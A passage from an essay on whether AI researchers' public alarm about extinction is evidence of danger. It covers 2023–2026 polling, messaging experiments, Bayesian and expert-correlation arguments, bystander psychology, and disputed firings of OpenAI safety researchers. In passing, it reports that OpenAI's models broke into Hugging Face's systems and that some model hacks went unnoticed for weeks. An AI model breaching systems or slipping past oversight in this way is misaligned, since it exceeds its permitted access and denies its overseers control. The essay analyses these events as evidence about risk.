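| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | none reported |
| AP-NORC, from Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | none reported |

The figure after the September wave is one point above Pew's from February and seven points below YouGov's from May. Even the one-point rise may not be real, because Pew counted unsure respondents separately, and among those who gave a definite answer, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly. Small differences between these polls also mean little. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks after its May poll, 59% of independents thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with 69% in May. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that far in three weeks, so differences in wording and chance probably explain most of the gap.

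Quinnipiac comes closer to a before-and-after comparison because it repeated a question. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, the figure was 53%. The large rise therefore came before the headlines, and they did not add to it. But the question concerns daily life, so a person could have become much more afraid of extinction in September without changing their answer.

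The best question for this purpose comes from the polling company YouGov, which since 2023 has asked people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the letter calling for a six-month pause, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by famous people, appeared that May. But when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults in November, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported that it was down to 36% of 1,110 adults by the end of 2024.

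The first big wave of expert alarm therefore left no lasting rise on this measure. It may have caused a temporary rise, because YouGov has no figure from before the pause letter and the 46% could have been a peak. British data from the same year also suggest a small effect. During the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when the press was full of apocalyptic warnings, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes this as essentially unchanged since YouGov last asked.

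American concern about the end of the human race then began to climb again, well before Coxon resigned. YouGov (2025) reported a rise between March and June 2025. By the time YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* came out, around the start of the September wave, the rise had become partisan. Among liberals, 61% were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Some or all of the interviews may have taken place before Coxon's thread, so these figures can't show its effect. But they do count against the simple view that expert warnings make the public as a whole more frightened, because conservatives' concern barely changed over three years of the same warnings.

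The AP-NORC poll had a similar split, with about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's May poll the two parties had been only nine points apart. Donald Trump publicly opposed a slowdown in September, and some Republicans may have followed him. Differences in the polls' wording could also explain part of the gap.

There are some signs that worry rose in September. YouGov titled its report on an 18 to 21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings. A story that large probably had some effect. But worry was already rising in the United States, so its continued rise there is weak evidence that the warnings contributed.

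There is no clean before-and-after comparison for the September wave. Our World in Data, which compiles long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The most promising way to fill the gap would be to re-interview people surveyed before September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed a panel of Americans about AI in February and March and reached 1,241 of them again in June and July. A third round with those people would show who changed their minds after September, and by how much, without the noise of drawing a new sample.

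### What the experiments show

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because the researchers decide who sees the alarming news. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. They wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes.

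They found no such distraction. People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but stayed just as concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Worrying more about one danger does not seem to make people worry less about another. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because newspapers have limited space on their front pages and Congress has limited time. In a University of Zurich press release (2025), Hoes said only that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

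The important result for the September wave is that headlines alone can raise fear of catastrophe. But a survey experiment measures what people say shortly after reading something, with no rival messages. In ordinary life a person may scroll past the headline, hear a senator dismiss it the next day and forget it by the following month. YouGov's figures fell between 2023 and 2024, as one would expect if such effects fade.

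A study at Harvard tested the effect of a public event, a much stronger exposure than a headline. The event, on 11 March 2026, drew about 180 people and was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Its co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous poll taken before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody much impeded the companies developing it.

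Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the mean estimate was already 50.5% when they arrived and rose to 56.9% by the time they left. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose between seven ranges, and the median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle move. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

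People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs, but presumably they had already heard the arguments. If the same holds for the general public, a story like Coxon's, which reached many people who had never thought about the subject, should have had more effect than another warning to a specialist audience. The samples are small, though, and people rated their own familiarity only after the event.

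We can learn almost nothing about what the public believes from a self-selected audience like this one, because people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unusual. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of 1,001 voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

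The *change* in answers is more informative because it compares each person with themselves. But it was measured only among people willing to attend, with no comparison group that heard a talk on something else. Some may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and they may have been less impressed. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.4. The two people on stage also measured the event's effect themselves, which matters a little.

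Neither study isolates the effect of expert alarm. The Harvard audience heard a worried man's reasons as well as his worry, and the headlines in the other study described dangers. To test whether people respond to the mood itself, a study would have to give two groups the same description of the risk and tell only one that AI researchers were frightened.

### Belief without urgency

Most people who say AI could kill everyone don't treat it as urgent. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as one of their top two issues.

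If 27% of voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction and 25% think so but don't prioritise AI, only about 2% think so and do prioritise it. They are roughly one in fourteen of those who think extinction is likely. About 4% of all voters prioritise AI without thinking extinction is likely, or one in eighteen of the remaining voters. Given the rounding, there may be no difference between the two groups. Believing that AI will probably end the human race appears to make a voter hardly any more likely to call it a top issue, and most of the voters who do call it one have some other reason.

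The other reason is often fear of losing work. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic reports that job loss was the top-ranked fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a poll in which 45% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the US economy and only 17% expected a positive one. AI is not the cause of extinction that people fear most. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes worried more Americans. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to pick up to three of the likeliest causes, 55% picked nuclear war.

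Part of the gap between belief and priority comes from how pollsters ask. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important. People asked to name their top two issues have to choose. Quinnipiac also made people choose, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

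The rest of the gap is psychological. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people: they avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they see nothing in the scenarios that connects to their own lives, whereas nearly everyone can picture a lost job or a child confiding in a chatbot. The paper's test of messages on 1,063 people supported the more concrete approach. Several of its authors work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that work, but they also had a reason to be honest about those that don't.

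Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks, which he could picture running up and down the interstate all day and night. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to exterminate humanity, and said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A voter may believe in a danger and still reasonably put other things first, if the danger seems distant or no candidate offers a credible way to reduce it. A stated belief in extinction may also be shallow, since ticking "likely" commits the respondent to nothing and the question usually sets no date.

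### Echo or independent worry?

Much of the public's worry about AI clearly has causes other than experts' alarm. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) trend tables show that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who believe AI will cut the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also connects young people's growing concern with jobs. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. All of this came before Coxon's thread. People could get these worries from their own workplaces and electricity bills, although AI executives' predictions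 of mass unemployment may have encouraged them.

Fear of extinction is different, because nobody can learn about that risk from daily life. People who believe that AI might kill everyone almost certainly got the idea from experts, journalists who quote them, or films. This part of public worry therefore mostly repeats what others have said, though selectively, since liberals have adopted the fear much more than conservatives and it faded for a while after 2023. Distrust of AI companies probably also links the two kinds of worry, and it may have helped Coxon's thread spread. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

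This limits what anyone can infer from public opinion about the danger. Worry about jobs and bills may be well founded, but it isn't evidence about extinction. Treating the 73% who are concerned about human survival as further support for the experts' warnings would mostly mean counting the same experts twice.

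## When does experts' alarm count as evidence of danger?

Expert alarm is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more likely if AI is on course to cause an existential catastrophe than if AI is not.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes this precise. It is simplest with odds. Someone who gives the dangerous world a 5% chance puts the odds of danger at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. To take account of the alarm, they multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the alarm is if AI is dangerous than if it is safe:

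odds after = odds before × (chance of alarm if dangerous ÷ chance of alarm if safe)

Suppose the odds of danger start at 1 to 19, or 5%, and a wave of alarm like that of September 2026 has a 60% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 30% chance in a safe one. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the wave raises the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%. If the chance in a safe world is only 6%, the ratio is 10 and the odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. The two results differ only because of the assumed chance of alarm in a safe world, which commentators on the September wave seldom discussed.

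The starting belief matters as much as the ratio.

| Belief before the alarm | After, with a ratio of 2 | After, with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |

Two people can agree on how strongly experts' alarm counts as evidence of danger and still reach very different estimates of the risk. A sceptic who put the risk at 2% at the end of September wasn't necessarily ignoring the experts.

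Experts' alarm can be evidence of danger only if their calm is evidence against it. If experts have a 60% chance of being alarmed in a dangerous world and a 30% chance in a safe one, their chances of being calm are 40% and 70%, so a calm September should have lowered a 5% belief in danger to about 3%. Someone who takes researchers' alarm as proof of danger, and their calm as proof that the labs are hiding the danger, isn't using either as evidence.

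Nobody has measured these chances, so an observer has to ask what else could produce a wave of alarm. In September, the other possible causes included anger about data centres, a press exclusive, and safety researchers who had worried about AI before anyone hired them. All of these could exist in a safe world, so the chance of seeing such a public wave in a safe world seems closer to 30% than 6%, and even 30% may be too low. A narrower piece of evidence can have a higher ratio. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no lab could keep scaling at full speed for much longer, which is harder to explain by anger about data centres.

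An observer also has to avoid counting the same alarm more than once. After July, it was public knowledge that more than a thousand lab employees were worried enough to sign a statement. This made the September replies less surprising whether or not the danger is real, and anyone who had already revised their belief in July had less reason to revise it again.

### Many voices, few opinions

A hundred worried experts may be no stronger evidence of danger than one if the others simply adopt that one's opinion. In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should judge experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once an observer has taken the guru's opinion into account, the followers' agreement adds nothing, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

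Goldman's proof uses the same likelihood ratio. When two experts both believe a claim, their combined ratio is the first expert's ratio multiplied by a fraction. That fraction is the chance that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the chance that they agree if it is false. It equals 1 for a blind follower, who always agrees, and for a follower who agrees 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. For their agreement to add evidence, the second expert needn't be independent of the first in every way, but must be at least somewhat more likely to agree when the first is right.

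If the first expert's alarm is twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, a likelihood ratio of 2, it raises a 5% belief in danger to about 10%. If a second expert would agree with the first 80% of the time in a dangerous world and 60% in a safe one, that agreement raises the belief to 12%. If the second expert judged independently, also with a ratio of 2, the belief would rise to 17%. Ten such independent experts would give a combined ratio of 1,024 and a belief of 98%. Hardly anyone thinks ten worried researchers settle the matter, so most people must already assume that researchers' opinions are related or that each opinion is very weak evidence.

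Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much correlation shrinks a crowd. Suppose *n* equally good experts estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between experts but leaves the error they share. If *v* is the variance of one expert's error (its average squared size, when errors are as often too high as too low), then the variance for the average of all *n* is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* unrelated experts would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

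*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Fifty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 50/25.5, or about two.

| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 50 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors, however many experts join. At a correlation of 0.5, the last forty-nine of fifty experts together add slightly less than one expert whose errors are unrelated to the group's. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called the result surprising and set out to explain why an extra correlated expert usually adds so little.

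The correlation between AI researchers' errors is unknown, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. Earlier studies found correlations between experts' judgements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009), which cites those studies, found that the most important cause is overlapping information, when the clues that experts rely on tend to point the same way. Similar training and open discussion also contribute. We can't put the correlations from medicine and economic modelling into the formula, because they describe experts' judgements and not their errors, and perfect forecasters would agree completely while making no errors.

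Many AI safety researchers read the same papers and forums, and colleagues at one company see the same test results. How independent their judgments are depends on the claim. When several Anthropic employees report that their colleagues are frightened, they are rather like separate witnesses to one event, since each has had different conversations. But they probably rely on much the same arguments when they estimate the chance of extinction, so they will all share any mistake in those arguments.

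Evidence can be strong even when the effective number is small. If two doctors examine a patient separately and agree on the diagnosis, that is a good reason to start treatment. The formula also doesn't show the direction of the shared error, so the researchers may all be too calm.

### The missing denominator

If 5,000 researchers work on advanced AI and 2% of them are alarmed, reporters have 100 alarmed researchers to quote, enough for months of stories. If 60% were alarmed, reporters would have 3,000, but an article with room for five quotations would look the same. The quotations show that some researchers are alarmed, but not what proportion.

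Choosing people at random would change this. Suppose a reporter called ten researchers at random. At least three of them would be alarmed about 99% of the time if 60% of all researchers were alarmed, but less than 0.1% of the time if 2% were.

The number of warnings can also rise while the share of worried researchers stays the same. If a field grows from 500 people to 5,000 and 2% are alarmed throughout, the number of potential whistleblowers rises from 10 to 100. Lichtenberg counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. To judge whether that is a lot, we would need to know how many people worked at those labs in those years and how many left for ordinary reasons.

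The July statement has the same gap, because Lichtenberg didn't say how many employees could have signed it. The 1,134 entries on the first day would be 23% of 5,000 eligible employees but only 6% of 20,000. Some who didn't sign may have been alarmed but too busy, or worried about their jobs. Nathan Lambert's informed impression, in Interconnects, was that a "substantial group" of lab employees share Coxon's views, but he hadn't counted them and wasn't sure they were a majority.

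The selection problem is much smaller among the companies' leaders, because we know roughly how many there are. Each frontier lab has one chief executive and only a few chief scientists and remaining co-founders. When OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed the July statement, reporters hadn't picked them from among thousands of people. But their signatures show concern about the pace of AI research more clearly than fear of extinction.

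### What are the experts expert in?

Goldman describes someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed who hears a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the stranger until they look and see that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. Whether to trust a speaker depends on whether the speaker is in a position to know the particular thing they are talking about.

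People who train AI models are in a good position to know how the models behave, but predicting what models will be able to do in three years is a different skill. Lambert grants that many insiders bet on AI early and have been right about its progress "again and again", but points out that this doesn't guarantee their next forecast. Predicting a social catastrophe also requires judging how governments, armies and rival companies would respond as the danger grew, and a career in machine learning teaches little about that. Lambert thinks that even at their own companies, insiders underrate how much human decisions and limited resources slow research down.

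Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will become powerful enough to destroy humanity this century, and a 10% chance that it would do so if it could. The observer's estimate of the total risk is then 5%. If the observer learns from insiders that AI is certain to become that powerful, the estimate rises to 10%. Insiders can justify raising it further only if they also know something about whether such an AI would destroy humanity. They know part of this, since they can see how well current methods of control work, but they can't see whether better methods will arrive in time or whether governments will step in.

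People talk past each other about experts' alarm partly because "expert" has two senses, which Goldman distinguishes. In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and can use them to answer new questions. In the weaker sense, an expert only has to know the evidence, the arguments and who holds which view. Alignment researchers are clearly experts on existential risk in the weaker sense, but nobody can show that they or their critics are experts in the strong sense. Deferring to alignment researchers because no one else has studied the problem as closely may be the best choice available, but their judgment could still be unreliable.

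### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun give estimates of the risk that differ more than a thousandfold. Their credentials don't help a layperson choose between them, because both are pioneers of modern neural networks. Counting their supporters would help only if the supporters had thought the matter through for themselves. Goldman wouldn't tell a layperson to believe creationists just because they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, since creationists rely more on their movement's leaders for their views.

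Experts' interests can strongly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect, because every expert they might consult has it. AI researchers have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, and the balance differs from person to person.

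Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best guide to which experts to trust. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day can look up and check. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right earns trust from people who know no astronomy. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked in the same way within a year or two, but forecasts of extinction can't.

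A layperson can't judge most of the technical premises in experts' arguments, but can see whether one side answers the other's objections while its own objections go unanswered. Goldman considers this a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, and warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is a practised debater.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that methods like these won't reliably give a layperson a better justified view. That seems about right for Hinton and LeCun, since two of the five tests are inconclusive and the best one doesn't apply to extinction. The tests work better on narrower questions, such as whether AI agents can break into a company's computers, where experts have made predictions that others have been able to check.

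### Does talking to each other make experts less reliable?

Critics often discount the agreement among AI safety researchers because the researchers constantly talk to one another. Experiments on group estimates suggest that talking can make a group's estimates less accurate or more accurate, depending on who listens to whom.

The best-known warning comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, gave five successive estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the others' estimates, or the average, for only some of the questions.

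Students who saw the others' answers gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. As the group's range of answers narrowed, the true answer tended to go from the middle of the range toward its edge. An outsider who consulted one of these groups would therefore have found similar, confident answers that were a worse guide to the truth than the original, more varied ones.

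Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, found nearly the opposite in a larger experiment, first published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. It had 1,360 participants, and those who could see others' answers were in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the spread of opinions also fell, by 43%, but the error of the group's median fell by 12% and that of its mean by 10%. People who revised their answers alone hardly improved.

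The groups improved because the people who were most accurate at the start changed their answers least, which pulled the others toward them. In the centralised networks, where one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else, the group followed that person. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the group toward the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) calls this the wisdom of the few.

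The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. If the members' average squared error is 100 and the variance is 80, the group's squared error is 20. If discussion cuts the variance to 30 and the group's squared error stays at 20, the members' average squared error must have fallen to 50. Lorenz's students therefore became more accurate individually even where the group did not, and Becker argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group.

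Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments, including these two, with 2,885 participants in all. They found that no network is best for every question. When a few people's wild overestimates drag the average up, a group can do better by following one person, who is unlikely to be one of those few.

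Researchers' estimates of existential risk have this lopsided shape, but that is only limited reassurance. In the model Almaatouq and colleagues used, everyone is equally likely to end up at the centre. In public debate about AI, journalists and recommendation algorithms help choose who is central, and they are more likely to choose someone with a striking estimate. The debate on X in September was highly centralised, with millions of people hearing from Coxon and Hubinger. Discussion inside a lab may be more like Becker's decentralised networks, though nobody has mapped it. Such discussion would improve researchers' judgement only if those who are right about the risk are also the hardest to sway, and people can be stubborn for many other reasons.

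All this talk has not produced a consensus. Prominent estimates still run from almost zero to almost 100%, so the narrow range that misled Lorenz's imaginary outsider would mainly mislead people who listen to a single circle.

### What insiders can see

None of this gives outsiders a good reason to ignore people inside the frontier labs, who see unreleased models, internal tests and failed safeguards that outsiders often can't check. Lambert notes that, by OpenAI's account, the model misbehaviour behind the Hugging Face breach developed over months. During that time, someone inside the company could have had a specific and excellent reason to worry, while an outsider who insisted on public evidence would have stayed calm.

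Access to secret evidence should also make insiders' alarm more informative. If AI were safe, the people with the best access would presumably see safeguards hold, and the most senior would tend to be the calmest. A senior Anthropic researcher reported instead that more senior people tend to be more worried. The same pattern at every lab would be hard to dismiss, though senior people have also spent longer around worried colleagues, which might explain some of their alarm.

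Alarm from an expert who changed their mind after seeing new evidence is a stronger sign of danger than alarm from one who was always afraid, because the second expert would probably be afraid even if AI were safe. Hinton thought for years that general AI was decades away and revised that view shortly before leaving Google. Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about what Coxon saw at the labs if Ben Goertzel is right that Coxon had feared AI for years before joining them.

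Insiders' testimony is most valuable when it concerns facts. Hubinger is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence, and the company could refute the claim that it has none by publishing one. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction combines such knowledge with judgements about the outside world that an outsider might make just as well.

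Experts' alarm is evidence of danger when it reflects information that outsiders don't have, and it adds less as that information becomes public. Suppose a credible insider reports that safeguards keep failing on an unreleased model, and that such failures are three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. A listener who trusts the report should raise their probability of a dangerous world from 5% to about 14%. If the company later publishes the details, the listener should stay at about 14%, because insiders' continuing alarm about those failures adds no new information.

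Insiders' access has limits, too. OpenAI didn't learn of some of its models' hacks for weeks, according to Lambert, who doubts that other labs are much quicker. This makes calm inside a lab less reassuring, because staff may not yet know about a problem. Lambert also complains that employees of OpenAI and especially Anthropic work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. If so, they may misread what they see, even though they see more than outsiders do.

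Lambert proposes that the labs be more open so that more scientists can study the problem. Amodei and Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. If they keep that promise, and the evaluators' errors are unrelated to those of the staff, adding one evaluator's opinion would provide about as much information as going from one employee's opinion to fifty, assuming employees' errors correlate at 0.5. Evaluators who trained with the staff and read the same forums would add much less.

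## Do experts say in public what they believe in private?

People can express more or less alarm about AI in public than they feel in private. Some people who build AI probably hide their fear, and others have reasons to show more fear than the evidence alone would give them. Nobody has measured either distortion well.

### Softened language

In his resignation thread, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but, in a part quoted by paddo, "express fear privately". Coxon was at least in a position to hear such conversations. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030 but liked the thread because it showed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. Still, the leaders can't have been hiding their fear completely,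 since the heads of three frontier labs signed the 2023 statement on extinction and Dario Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance of things going very badly. Coxon's complaint was mostly about tone. On the day Evan Hubinger posted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, paddo notes, the company's official line was that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes how people deciding whether to speak honestly weigh the chance of changing what society does, the risk to their reputation, and the relief of not pretending. One person among thousands rarely changes what society does, so the choice usually depends on whether the relief outweighs the risk to their reputation.

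People differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Kuran's model of sudden revolutions can be applied to ten researchers who are all privately alarmed about AI. The first speaks out whatever the others do. The second and third each wait until two others have spoken, the fourth waits for three, the fifth for four, and so on up to the ninth, who waits for eight. The tenth never speaks. Only the first researcher speaks out, because the second and third are each waiting for two others. Now suppose the second becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other. The second speaks, which is enough for the third, then the fourth, and soon nine of the ten are publicly alarmed, though nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

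A small change in what people dare to say can therefore set off a sudden wave of alarm. This fits the speed of the replies to Coxon, but so would a group of people who had never thought a public post was worthwhile. July's statement by lab employees is better evidence of social pressure, because nearly a quarter of its first-day signatories withheld their names even though the statement was mild.

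### The smoke-filled room

People can also hide fear when no one is threatening their reputation. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, an experiment with male students at Columbia University. The students, who expected an interview about city life, were filling in a questionnaire in a waiting room when smoke began to come through a small vent in the wall. The experimenters watched for up to six minutes, by which time the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see.

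| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 24 students, in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups. The nine who didn't report it while sitting with the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept working on the questionnaire. Students who didn't report the smoke later said they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or even a "truth gas", and they mostly denied that the other people had influenced them.

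Latané and Darley proposed that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. People may also feel less responsible for acting when others are present, and this experiment can't fully separate the two causes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky argued that smoke under a door is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that an alarm's main use is to let everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expected no equivalent alarm for advanced AI. People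 could always argue about the signs, and researchers would keep glancing at each other and looking calm. Anyone who waited for experts to show fear before taking the danger seriously might therefore wait until it was too late.

On this account, experts usually hide fear, so their calm is very weak evidence of safety and their alarm is more informative. Suppose embarrassment is so strong that researchers would look calm 90% of the time if AI were dangerous and 95% of the time if it were safe. Their calm should then lower a 5% belief in danger only to about 4.7%. Their alarm should raise it to nearly 10%, because they would be twice as likely to show alarm if AI were dangerous.

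Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck* (2021). "Groupstruck" is Grace's word for people who don't act because of how the group around them behaves. Grace agreed that this happens but doubted that a fire alarm is a good model of how to fix it. People often ignore real fire alarms, and when they do leave, it isn't obvious that they were waiting for social permission. Groups also respond to many dangers that have no alarm, as evidence builds up and more people talk about it. Grace thought the analogy fails for AI because the conversation lasts for years, so people can investigate, argue and admit to a little concern. The students had only a few minutes with silent strangers, and had to choose between sitting still and making a fuss.

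Grace seems to have been closer to right about what happened next. No single event made it acceptable for researchers to voice fear, but the 2023 letters, the July statement and the September replies each made it less awkward. The organizers of the 2023 statement on extinction said this was their purpose. Yudkowsky's point that warning signs would be open to dispute has also held up. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, some people saw an early loss of control, and others saw an ordinary security failure.

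The students in the experiment copied each other's calm, but people can copy alarm in the same way. A researcher in a San Francisco office in late 2026 may well see colleagues who seem frightened. If it has become embarrassing there to say that AI will probably be fine, pluralistic ignorance would make the researchers seem more afraid than they are.

### The cost of speaking

The risk of losing a job is a more concrete reason for silence. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their worry that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals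 had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

The two sides agree on very little. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. The three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

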